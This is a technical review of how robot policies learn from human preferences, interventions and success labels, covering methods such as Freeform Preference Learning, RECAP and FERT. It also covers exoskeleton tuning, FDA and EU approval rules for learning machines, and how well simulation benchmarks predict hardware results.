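Suppose a robot has to put toast on a plate. In rollout A it uses the spatula but drops the toast, and in rollout B it plates the toast neatly but picks it up with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In Freeform Preference Learning, annotators choose the better rollout separately on each axis, such as hygiene, speed or plating quality, rather than overall. They can also call the rollouts equal on an axis, and the software then drops that label.

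One reward model covers all the axes. It is a pretrained vision-language model that receives a question, such as what the score for speed is, followed by images from two cameras. It scores the rollout up to each sampled moment, and the total is R(rollout | axis). The loss for one pair adds up the usual Bradley-Terry loss over the axes:

loss = −Σ ln σ(R(better rollout | axis) − R(worse rollout | axis)),

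where σ is the logistic function, and which rollout is better can change from axis to axis. In the toast example, suppose the model puts A ahead by 1 on hygiene and B ahead by 1 on plating. Each term is then 0.31, for a total loss of 0.63. A model with only one score per rollout can't fit both judgements. Its lowest possible loss on them is 1.39, which it reaches by scoring A and B equally and so learning nothing from the pair.

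The axes are ordinary words, so the model can treat "fast" and "speed" as related. However, the researchers fixed the axes in advance for three of the four physical tasks. Annotators wrote their own axes only for the toast task, where 295 pairs of rollouts received about 1,477 labels, or about five per pair.

#### From scores to a policy

The policy doesn't explore to find higher rewards. It imitates all the recorded rollouts, good and bad, but also receives each rollout's scores as part of its instruction. Training maximises

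Σ log π(action | situation, axes, scores of the whole rollout).

The policy thus learns what both careful and careless rollouts look like. At run time, the user asks for high scores. The researchers express each score as the number of standard deviations from the average, which makes it easier to request values within the range of the data.

This suits hardware because a failed rollout is still useful as a low-scoring example, and the robot never has to try random actions. The policy also starts from π0.5, a pretrained VLA. The researchers used a total of 128 to 400 rollouts per task, and on at least two tasks they collected and labelled these in rounds. For the shorts-folding task, annotators first judged mainly whether each fold happened, then paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment in later rounds.

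#### The results on four tasks

All four tasks used a Franka arm. The table shows success rates from about 20 rollouts per method. "Imitation" copies the original data, and "filtered imitation" adds the successful rollouts to that data. The two "overall label" rows use the same kind of policy as Freeform Preference Learning, but with labels only for which rollout is better overall.

| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
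|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Filtered imitation | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall label, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall label, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The reported gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between the average scores of Freeform Preference Learning and filtered imitation. The average gain over the best alternative on each task is 30 points. The cube task favours Freeform Preference Learning because it tests whether a user can choose among three bowls by changing the requested scores, and the other policies have no comparable control. Imitation scores 33% on this task, the same as random choice would. Without the cube task, the lead over filtered imitation is still 33 points.

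The extra labels alone don't explain the gain. For toast, the researchers collected 1,492 overall labels, slightly more than the number of labels by axis, but the resulting policy succeeded in only 10% of rollouts. For shorts, matching the number of labels by axis would have taken too long, so they stopped at 1,336 overall labels, which still took more time to collect than the labels by axis.

A simulated test suggests that how the policy uses the reward matters as much as the axes. The robot had to put two objects in the right containers, in the right order, without dropping them. Freeform Preference Learning succeeded 84% of the time. A policy with the same kind of reward model succeeded only 18% of the time when the researchers averaged the axes and used the average to weight the training data. A policy given a single overall score as part of its instruction succeeded 79% of the time.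 Separate axes therefore added little in that simulation, but much more on the physical tasks, where an overall judgement was harder to make.

The method can also combine qualities that never appear together in its data. In another simulated task, the recorded robot placed a nut quickly on the left peg but only slowly on the right. When asked for both speed and the right peg, the policy took about 253 time steps, while policies trained on overall labels took more than 390.

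### Pushing a policy beyond its starting range

Reward-conditioned imitation needs examples of the desired behaviour, or at least of its parts. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated rounds of preference feedback could guide a physical robot towards behaviour it almost never produced at the start.

In each round, the robot runs its current policy and a user selects the best rollouts, typically 40% of them. The policy learns to generate two kinds of behaviour, one resembling the selected rollouts and the other resembling all successful rollouts so far. A technique called classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference. In idealised form, the probability of a rollout in the next round is proportional to

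p(rollout) × [p(rollout | selected) / p(rollout)]^w,

where w sets the strength. If the user always selects a certain kind of rollout, it is 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as common among the selected ones as overall. With w = 2, its weight grows by a factor of 6.25. A kind that the user selects 40% of the time keeps its original weight. Each round can produce slightly more extreme behaviour, which the user can select in the next.

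The robot, a WidowX arm, had to pick up a cube and put it on a plate. π0.5 never succeeded without further training, so the researchers first trained it on 100 demonstrations. They then used three rounds of 50 rollouts to favour higher lifts, which raised the cube's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres, enough to clear an obstacle. Another three rounds added only 0.6 centimetres. In a separate experiment, five rounds of 30 rollouts cut the time per attempt from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds, but in simulation, stronger steering lowered it by 20% to 30%.

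These are large changes for 150 labelled rollouts each, and the robot produced every rollout itself. Height and speed are easy to measure, though, so an engineer could have ranked the rollouts with a sensor or a stopwatch. The experiment shows that repeated selection can substantially change a physical robot's policy, but it doesn't test whether people can steer a policy towards qualities that are hard to define.

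### Peeling with a knife

Peeling is closer to that harder case, because a good peel has to look right and depends on contact forces. Practice also uses up food quickly, since a potato provides only about six strokes. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) used two stages of training to teach a Kinova arm to peel.

The robot first learned by imitation. A person steered the arm through 50 strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes, while cameras and a force sensor recorded each one. The resulting policy uses both the images and the force readings, and outputs ten movement commands per second. A separate controller adjusts the motors 500 times per second, letting the knife yield slightly when it meets resistance. On potatoes, the full policy succeeded in four of five trials, and a version without force readings succeeded in three of five.

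Next, one expert rated the recorded strokes. These labels are ratings, not the comparisons that most preference-based methods use. For every half-second, the expert chose one of six categories, such as "nominal" for the ideal thickness or "excessive". Each whole stroke also received a score from 0 to 9 for its length, continuity and appearance. A lookup table turns both ratings into numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward is

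r = α × thickness + (1 − α) × overall quality,

with α set to 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. When the thickness value is below 0.1, the reward is just that value. On an apple, a moment of ideal thickness in a short, thin stroke gets 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925. A neural network then learned to predict these rewards. On strokes it had not seen, it ranked more than 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert.

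To use the reward, Lin and colleagues froze the original policy and trained a small network to correct it:

final action = original action + correction.

The correction network learns the difference between the original policy's action and the recorded action. Steps with higher rewards count exponentially more, and a penalty keeps the corrections small. Training uses only the recorded demonstrations, so the robot doesn't use up any potatoes on exploration. But the policy mainly learns to copy the better parts of what a person has already shown it. Lin and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning on the robot as a later step.

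| Policy | Apple success | Apple quality (0–9) | Potato success | Potato quality (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3 of 5 | 3.8 | 4 of 5 | 5.9 |
| With learned correction | 5 of 5 | 7.1 | 5 of 5 | 7.3 |

The gain of "up to 40%" is two extra successes in five apple trials. If the correction had no effect, there would still be a 22% chance that both failures fell in the imitation group. The quality scores are more persuasive, particularly for apples, because they nearly double and don't depend on the researchers' cutoff for success.

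Lin and colleagues also tested ten alternative designs, including using only one kind of rating, training without a separate correction network and keeping only the best-rated steps. None succeeded more often than plain imitation with either food, and seven failed every apple trial and succeeded in at most three of five potato trials. With five trials per design, some of this is chance, and picking the best of eleven designs tends to overstate how well it works. Still, preference-based fine-tuning can clearly damage a working policy. The rewards also reflect one expert's standards, and the researchers set the lookup tables and weights separately for each food.

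### Treating interventions as preferences

Someone usually watches a physical robot while it trains and takes over when it is about to do something wrong. Each intervention provides a preference comparison, since the person's action was apparently better than the one the robot would have taken. Collecting these comparisons takes no extra viewing time because the supervisor is already watching.

Mo and colleagues use this in OHP-RL. Before training, they store a few successful demonstrations. Whenever the supervisor takes over, the software records the person's action as preferred and the policy's proposed action as rejected. The robot also earns an ordinary reward of 1 when an image classifier decides that it has completed the task. The policy learns from both signals, and the preference part of its loss is

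β × (distance to the person's action − distance to the rejected action),

which falls as the policy's action moves towards the person's and away from the rejected one.

The factor β controls how much the preference counts in each situation. A supervisor's action isn't always the best one, and the policy may eventually find something better. For situations where someone intervened, the software therefore trains β towards

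σ(estimated future reward of the person's action − estimated future reward of the policy's current action).

The total reward for a task is at most 1, so the two estimates should differ by no more than about 1. That would keep this target between roughly 0.27 and 0.73, with 0.5 meaning the two actions look equally good. In situations from the robot's own practice, training pushes β towards zero so that the policy doesn't apply the supervisor's advice where nobody gave any.

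The experiments used a Franka arm on three tasks: pressing a bell from above without tipping it over, pushing a ball, and moving a deformable sand bag. The table shows success rates after training, when the robot acted without human help. HIL-SERL is a version of SERL that adds human interventions.

| Method | How it uses interventions | Press bell | Push ball | Move sand bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
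| HG-DAgger | Imitates them, with no task reward | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | Adds them to its stored experience | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | Keeps the policy close to an imitation of them | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| HACO | Learns values from them, with no task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP* | Learns values from them and from the task reward | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| OHP-RL | Compares them with the rejected actions | 100% | 70% | 68% |

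OHP-RL has a clear advantage on the ball task. Three methods reached 100% on the bell task, and OHP-RL's lead over SiLRI on the sand-bag task is too small to matter. The percentages are all even numbers, which would fit 50 trials per method, and the sand-bag lead would then be a single trial.

Another sand-bag test gives a better reason to treat interventions as comparisons. Supervisors normally moved the arm near the right path. When they only moved it to a safe area, SiLRI's success fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. Moving to safety is better than continuing towards an accident but is a poor action to imitate, so it is better treated as a comparison than as a demonstration.

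Preferences alone were not enough, however. Without reinforcement learning from the task reward, OHP-RL pressed the bell only 34% of the time. With β fixed at 0.5, it succeeded 76% of the time. OHP-RL thus helps ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks where a camera can recognise success, but it doesn't supply the reward that a task such as peeling lacks.

The same idea works with large pretrained policies. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) fine-tunes π0.5 on 50 demonstrations, then freezes it. It pairs each ten-step stretch of human control with the ten steps the frozen policy would have taken from the same starting point. A preference model trained on these pairs guides the policy while it runs. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the policy keeps making predictions while the person is in control, and the software pairs the unaccepted predictions with the actions the robot carried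 out. The policy stays fixed until data collection ends, so the supervisor never has to deal with a changing policy.

### What the timing of an intervention adds

People often intervene late, because they are distracted or hope that the robot will recover. If a supervisor takes the wheel just before a car hits a tree, the recording shows how to avoid the tree, but not how to avoid leaving the road. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect on a simulated humanoid, using a program as the supervisor. With equally large datasets, an imitation method scored 4,165 when delays were short and 3,343 when they were long.

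Their remedy is to ask supervisors afterwards how late they intervened, on a scale from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The software can then compare stretches of driving. If a person intervened at level 3 in one stretch and would have intervened at level 2 in another but didn't, the driving in the first was probably worse. These comparisons train a Bradley-Terry model of cost, and the policy learns to keep that cost low.

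With human supervisors on a simulated motorway, this policy crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for imitation alone. The rate was 83% for a policy that combined imitation with ordinary preference comparisons, even though it had at least as many comparisons as there were interventions. Part of the gain came from data collected during additional driving without a supervisor. Without that data, the rate was 50%. The improvements at a roundabout and an intersection were much smaller.

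Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied timing on a physical arm in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, using 876 corrections by 120 people supervising pick-and-place tasks. They drew two kinds of comparison from each correction. The first ranked the person's correction above the robot's planned movement at matching points along the path. The second ranked each moment before the intervention above the next, assuming that the person saw the behaviour getting steadily worse.

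The comparisons after the intervention were best for working out where the person wanted the object to go. Those before it best predicted when someone would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, against 1.2 seconds for those after it. Assuming instead that the behaviour first improves and then gets worse gave poorer results on both tests. Models that combined both kinds of comparison worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data as for those whose corrections were.

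That is useful evidence that a correction contains more information than the corrected movement alone. But training also used the true goal positions, which a robot wouldn't have in a new task. Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a policy, so it is still untested whether a robot that learned from these comparisons would need fewer corrections.

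## What do robots in commercial and clinical use learn from?

Commercial robots learn mainly from demonstrations and from the corrections people make when a robot goes wrong. Newer methods add a label for whether each attempt succeeded. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π0 and π0.5 models, reports that this combination more than doubled hourly output on some of its hardest tasks. Neither of the company's two reinforcement learning methods described here uses human comparisons of behaviours. Pairwise preferences suit exoskeletons better, because the wearer feels the result, but the trials below were small and included only able-bodied people. Approval rules also make it harder to give each user a different policy or to keep changing a policy after testing.

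### Robots at customer sites

Two partner companies describe their robots in *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026). Weave's robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. Both companies adapted their models by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained VLA to imitate recorded actions. Remote staff take over when a robot gets stuck, and Ultra uses data from these interventions to improve the next model.

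Weave reports that adding its own data to the model's pretraining halved the interventions per load of laundry and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. Ultra reports that its robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Physical Intelligence had published its reinforcement learning method three months earlier, but the partners' charts compare only models trained by imitation.

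Less is public about how Google DeepMind trains its robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces the company's latest VLA, which DeepMind and its partners tested on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bins and sorted them into the order the line needed, with a reported success rate of 96%. According to the Chinese news article *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the length of the task or the pace of the line. The article covers the results but not the human feedback behind them, so the pilot is not evidence for or against training on preferences.

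### How RECAP works

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP in *π\*0.6*. RECAP starts from a VLA pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned on demonstrations of the target task. It then repeats four steps.

1. **Collect attempts.** The robot performs the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert watches some of the attempts and takes over to correct mistakes.
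2. **Train a value function.** This network predicts how well an attempt will go from its current situation. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end and a large negative number at a failed one. The value is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left, and much lower when failure is likely.
3. **Estimate the advantage of each action.** The advantage measures whether things went better than the value function expected:

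   advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + value after those steps − value now.

4. **Retrain the policy.** If the advantage is above a threshold, the software adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the robot's instruction, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with these tags attached. When the robot works, it receives the positive tag.

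Suppose the value function predicts that 3,000 steps remain, which is a minute at the robot's 50 commands per second. Fifty steps later it predicts 2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, so the robot has progressed faster than predicted. If the second prediction is instead 2,980, the advantage is −30, and the action gets a negative tag if the threshold is zero.

The value function helps find mistakes that a success label can't locate. Physical Intelligence's article on *π\*0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that picks up the handle of an espresso machine's filter at the wrong angle and later fails to insert the filter. The success label records only that the attempt failed. A good value function's output drops at the grasp, so the grasp gets the negative tag.

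Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the new data counts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they lowered the share to 10% to favour faster actions. They always tag human corrections as positive, whatever the value function predicts. In each round, they retrain from the pretrained model instead of the latest policy, to keep the policy from drifting.

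Freeform Preference Learning also asks the policy for good behaviour at run time, but RECAP tags individual actions instead of scoring whole rollouts.

### What RECAP achieved

The tests covered laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes. The final policy had more than twice as many successes per hour on espresso and on a varied set of clothes as a policy fine-tuned only on demonstrations. It also cut failures on these tasks by about half or more. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied clothes. On box assembly, output fell after the first round of RECAP and doubled only after the second.

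The company also ran the robots for long periods. Amin and colleagues report that one made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. But the company's article lists the espresso run as 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, or 18 hours. It also describes a robot assembling 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs show endurance, but we can't calculate a success rate from them without a count of failed attempts.

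On espresso and boxes, the gain could have come from the practice, the corrections or both, because no comparison tested the corrections alone. The T-shirt task gives clearer evidence for practice, because it used no corrections and two rounds of practice raised output by 50%. Two other algorithms did much worse with the same data, including one that gives poor actions less weight instead of tagging them.

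In another test, RECAP taught the robot to stop folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down, and the success rate reached 97%. The paper's main text describes this as learning without corrections, but its appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment.

The table shows how much practice each task took after the initial demonstrations. The last column is calculated as if every attempt ran to the time limit used in testing.

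| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Time limit | Robot time at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | 200 seconds | 33 hours |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | 500 seconds | 102 hours |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | 200 seconds | 47 hours |
| Box assembly | 1,200 | 720 | 600 seconds | 320 hours |

Labelling is a small part of the work. At 4 seconds each, the 843 espresso labels would take 56 minutes. Amin and colleagues' raters probably needed longer because they judged several aspects of quality, which the software then combined into one verdict. People also have to reset the scene after each attempt and supply the corrections. Amin and colleagues list all three jobs as reasons the system is not fully autonomous.

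### Later methods from the same company

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce the practice a robot needs for precise work, such as driving a screw or plugging in a cable. They froze the VLA and compressed its internal representation of the scene into a short list of numbers. A small network used these numbers to adjust the VLA's proposed movements, with a penalty for straying too far from what the VLA proposed. Because only small networks train during practice, the robot can improve within minutes or a few hours.

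The human signals are the same as in RECAP. A supervisor marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the robot also learns from interventions. On a difficult screw-insertion task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%, but the robot still fails often enough to need someone nearby. Across the four tasks tested, the robot did the hardest part of the work up to three times faster.

RECAP produces a separate specialist model for each task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a general model trained partly on the specialists' recorded attempts, annotated with speed and quality. The company reports that this model matches the specialists' success rates on laundry, espresso and boxes, and sometimes works faster. Human judgements given to train one policy can therefore help train another. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers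 upload data and fine-tune its models for their own robots.

### Learning across 96 robots

A growing fleet needs more corrections, and each one requires a skilled operator. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested whether robots could stop relying on corrections after an initial period. The researchers first trained π0 on demonstrations, then on corrections collected on several robots. After that, operators only labelled attempts as successes or failures and reset the scene.

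The method, FERT, imitates only successful attempts and uses failures to decide which parts to practise most. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the attempt ended. It searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, usually keeps the ten best matches, and adds about a second on either side of each. The policy then trains on these stretches more often. If one robot drops a phone while lowering it into a box, for example, the shared policy trains more on other robots' successful placements.

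The table gives success rates over 120 trials per task, on two robots that had not collected any of the training data.

| Task | Robots in training | After corrections | After FERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charge a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assemble a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Package a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

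Training on corrections raised the average from 36.3% to 81.0%, and FERT raised it to 97.3%. Six people who steered the robots by hand averaged about 80.6%, almost the same as the policy trained on corrections, so collecting more of their movements might have added little. FERT could do better than the operators because it copied only successful attempts and concentrated on the difficult moments.

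FERT also outperformed the researchers' version of RECAP by an average of 11.5 percentage points. But that version had only one round of training on a fixed dataset, while FERT kept collecting attempts with improved policies. On phone packaging, the RECAP version scored 75.0%, lower than the policy it started from. The comparison doesn't show that FERT would beat RECAP as Physical Intelligence uses it.

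Robots still need a lot of human work even when people don't correct them. Packaging a phone takes two to three minutes. If each attempt takes two and a half minutes, and labelling and resetting take another half-minute, 96 robots would keep 16 people busy. A fault also interrupted one of the robots every 22 minutes on average, but the others kept running and the fleet lost only 1.3% of its total running time.

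### When the corrections are poor

RECAP treats every correction as good. That is less reasonable for a humanoid robot, because the operator has to match the robot's posture and control its fingers without feeling what they touch. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, found that even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the hand back after taking over. On both tasks tested, a policy that imitated the corrections did worse than one trained only on demonstrations.

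ROVE therefore separates the operator's initial adjustment to the robot from the later period when the task moves forward. It places the failure penalty at the end of the adjustment, so the value function doesn't learn to rate the hesitant movements highly. It also trains the value function to be optimistic by giving prediction errors weight τ when the outcome is better than predicted and 1 − τ when it is worse. With τ = 0.9, for example, a better outcome would pull the prediction up nine times as strongly as an equally large shortfall would pull it down. The prediction then reflects what a good recovery can achieve rather than an average one, though it may also overvalue a recovery that succeeded by luck.

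Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% for erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread in a toaster. OHP-RL treats interventions as comparisons, which is another way to avoid copying poor corrections.

### Why success labels instead of comparisons?

Amin and colleagues chose success labels because the labels apply to almost any task. Neither they nor the fleet study compared success labels with pairwise preferences, so there is no direct evidence about which works better for these robots. Success labels still have several practical advantages.

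People agree more about whether an attempt succeeded than about how well it was done, as the 95% agreement in PROVE suggests. An operator can also label an attempt as soon as it ends, without finding another to compare it with, which helps when robots finish at different times. The label also provides a fixed standard, whereas a comparison between two failed attempts shows which was better but not that both were useless to the customer. Once people have marked the successes, the software can time them.

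Interventions show the robot what to do, which neither kind of label does. If a robot has wedged a box against a shelf, a person can reject that attempt repeatedly without showing the robot how to free the box.

Success labels become less informative as a policy improves. Each label carries one bit of information when half of the attempts succeed, but only 0.14 bits on average when 98% succeed, because the label is nearly always the same. A comparison between two successful attempts could still carry up to one bit, if people can tell them apart. Preferences may therefore be most useful late in training, when the robot does the job but clumsily.

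Developers can also define success more strictly. In the T-shirt test, a shirt with its collar facing down counted as a failure, so the robot learned this detail of quality from pass-or-fail labels. This works when someone can write the standard down, but less well for comfort, which differs between people and isn't visible to an observer.

### Tuning exoskeletons by feel

A powered exoskeleton moves or supports the wearer's legs. An observer can see the wearer stumble but can't tell whether the motor pushes too early or the step feels too long. The wearer can try two settings for a few steps each and say which feels better. The device often has only a few settings to choose, so a short session can be enough.

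Researchers at Caltech tested whether an exoskeleton's gait could be tuned to its wearer's preferences in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2020), with three able-bodied people. The wearer tried one gait after another, said which felt better and could suggest changes. The software estimated how much the wearer would like each gait and used those estimates to choose the next one. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), by the same group, had six able-bodied participants and adjusted six features of the gait, including step length and step width. To keep the search manageable, the software explored one line through the possible settings at a time.

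In *The Role of User Preference in the Customized Control of Robotic Exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) tested how consistently wearers choose their settings. Twenty-four able-bodied people, half of them with technical knowledge of exoskeletons, adjusted the strength and timing of an ankle exoskeleton's push by feel while walking, without seeing the values. When they repeated the task, their choices matched to within 1.7 newton-metres of torque and 1.5% of the walking cycle. Participants adjusted the settings directly instead of comparing pairs, but the results show that people can have repeatable preferences about a robot they wear.

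Preferred settings also changed with walking speed, so the choices from one session may not last. None of these trials included patients. A person with a complete spinal cord injury may have no feeling in their legs and would then have to judge a gait by balance, effort or pressure on the upper body. The results support using preferences to tune exoskeletons, but they don't show that patients benefit.

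These systems also avoid much of the risk of preference-based training, because the wearer chooses among workable gaits and the policy doesn't learn to walk from scratch. Unsafe exploration would matter even more on a robot strapped to the person giving the labels.

### What approval requires when a robot keeps learning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places powered leg exoskeletons for medical use in Class II, its middle risk category. Kim and colleagues note that the requirements include software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

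Since December 2022, US law has allowed another route, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in advance, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. In its guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

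This kind of plan could suit an exoskeleton that adjusts the timing of its push within tested limits. It suits open-ended learning less well, because the manufacturer would have to describe in advance how the policy might change.

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers robots such as factory arms and generally applies from 20 January 2027. Medical exoskeletons fall mainly under EU medical device rules. The Machinery Regulation uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for systems that change through learning. Manufacturers must consider the hazards that such changes could foreseeably create after sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

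The strictest rules apply when machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. If that function is self-evolving, an independent body must assess it before sale. A learned policy that only folds shirts would not trigger this requirement by itself if a separate, fixed system stops the arm. Keeping safety functions separate from the learned policy therefore helps with approval as well as with the reward errors described earlier.

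The regulation may also treat a change made after sale as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it and it either creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever made the change then takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machine. A software update can count, so a company that retrains a customer's robot would need to know whether the original risk assessment covers the change.

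Neither set of rules bans learning, but a robot that learns can require a lot of testing. A developer who wants 95% confidence that a policy fails dangerously in fewer than 1% of runs needs about 300 test runs, even if no dangerous failures occur. Testing a separate policy for each of thirty users would take about 9,000 runs, while testing three shared policies, as in PREC's grouping of users, would take about 900. If the policies change every month, the developer has to repeat some or all of those runs each time.

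The fleet study's 120 trials per policy would fall well short of this standard. On phone packaging, 118 of the 120 trials succeeded, which is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.5% to 6%. Most of those failures would be harmless in packing, but the same uncertainty would be unacceptable if a failure meant that a patient fell.

Fixed settings can personalise a robot without requiring a new policy to be validated for every user. If an exoskeleton had two settings with five levels each, testing each of the 25 combinations 300 times would take 7,500 runs, regardless of the number of users. Each wearer could then choose the setting they prefer from the tested combinations.

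## Does a higher benchmark score predict a better physical robot?

Policies that score higher in simulation tend to do better on a physical robot when the simulator closely copies the robot's surroundings and the policies differ widely in ability. General-purpose benchmarks predict hardware performance less reliably, and a lead of a few points on one is weak evidence that a policy will do better on a physical robot. No published study appears to have been designed to measure this link for preference-based methods. The nearest evidence is a comparison of six methods on one robot arm, in which the best method in simulation was also the best on hardware, but the order of the other five changed.

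### Measuring the agreement

Researchers can test this by scoring the same policies in simulation and on a physical robot, then checking how well the scores agree. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, argue that it is enough for the policy that does better on the robot to also do better in simulation, even if the success rates differ.

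Two common measures are Pearson's r, which is 1 when the paired scores lie on a rising straight line, and Spearman's ρ, which uses only the order of the policies. For n policies without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) gives an example with five VLAs. When the researchers changed the lighting and image quality, the physical order from best to worst was GR00T N1.7, π0.5, π0, GR00T N1.6 and π0-FAST. In a simulator called VLA-Arena, it was π0.5, π0-FAST, π0, GR00T N1.7 and GR00T N1.6. The squared rank differences add up to 20, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0, which means the simulated order did not predict the physical one.

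Spearman's ρ ignores how much the misranked policies differ in performance. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 30% of the time on the robot. ρ is 0.5 whether the simulator swaps the top two or the bottom two, though the second mistake is more serious. Li, Hsu and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they find the largest gap in physical success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks against it, then average these gaps. Swapping the top two gives (5 + 5 + 0)/3, or 3.3 points, and swapping the bottom two gives 30 points.

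Rank violation ignores the size of the gap in simulation. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the policy that did better on the robot also scored higher in simulation in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, one policy succeeded 40% of the time on the robot and 37.5% in simulation, while the other succeeded 35% of the time on the robot and 73.75% in simulation. The rank violation is only 5 points, but the simulated gap of 36.25 points would have made a developer very confident in the policy that did worse on the robot. The 5-point gap on the robot could also be due to chance, so that policy may not actually be worse.

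### Results for robot policies in general

Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that imitate two common physical set-ups. They tested policies such as RT-1-X and Octo in about 1,500 episodes and found a strong correlation between simulated and physical performance. SIMPLER was much worse at predicting the physical performance of the newer policies in *A Practical Recipe*. A simulator may therefore fail to rank newer policies correctly even if it ranked older ones correctly.

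The table shows more recent results. The three simulators in the middle rows share one set of physical tests, and their figures are averages over several kinds of change to the scene, instructions or objects.

| Simulator | Policies | Rollouts | Correlation with physical results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS | 4 | 480 physical, 1,200 simulated | r = 0.90 |
| SIMPLER | 5 | 1,115 physical, 11,800 simulated across all three | ρ = 0.40 |
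| VLA-Arena | 5 | as above | ρ = 0.58 |
| REALM | 5 | as above | ρ = 0.70 |
| RoboWorld | 8 | 4,186 simulated, compared with RoboArena's physical results | r = 0.99, ρ = 0.97 |

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns short videos of a real scene into a simulated copy, which takes a person less than 20 minutes. Across six scenes, the lowest correlation between simulated and physical scores was 0.81. The simulated scores also correlated with RoboArena's physical scores (r = 0.98).

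The same policies show how poorly an ordinary benchmark can predict physical performance. Jain and colleagues ran each one 4,500 times on LIBERO, a widely used suite of simulated manipulation tasks. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although some did well on the physical robot and others did poorly. The tasks no longer separated the policies, and more simulated runs would not have helped, because the random error in a 92% success rate over 4,500 runs is only about 0.4 points.

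*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network instead of a physics simulator. The network generates the video that the robot's cameras would record after each action, and the policy responds to that video. GPT-4o then scores task progress from 0 to 5. Testing all eight policies took about 100 GPU hours. An earlier video model did much worse in Jain and colleagues' tests because it often generated impossible object movements during contact. Good results from one video model therefore don't establish that others are reliable.

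Even with realistic simulators, the policies had to be adjusted somewhat. Jain and colleagues briefly trained each policy on simulated demonstrations from other scenes, because small differences in lighting and shadow otherwise made the rankings unreliable. A similar step raised REALM's ρ from 0.70 to 0.88. In both studies, too much of this training weakened the agreement between simulated and real results.

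### Why a high correlation can mislead

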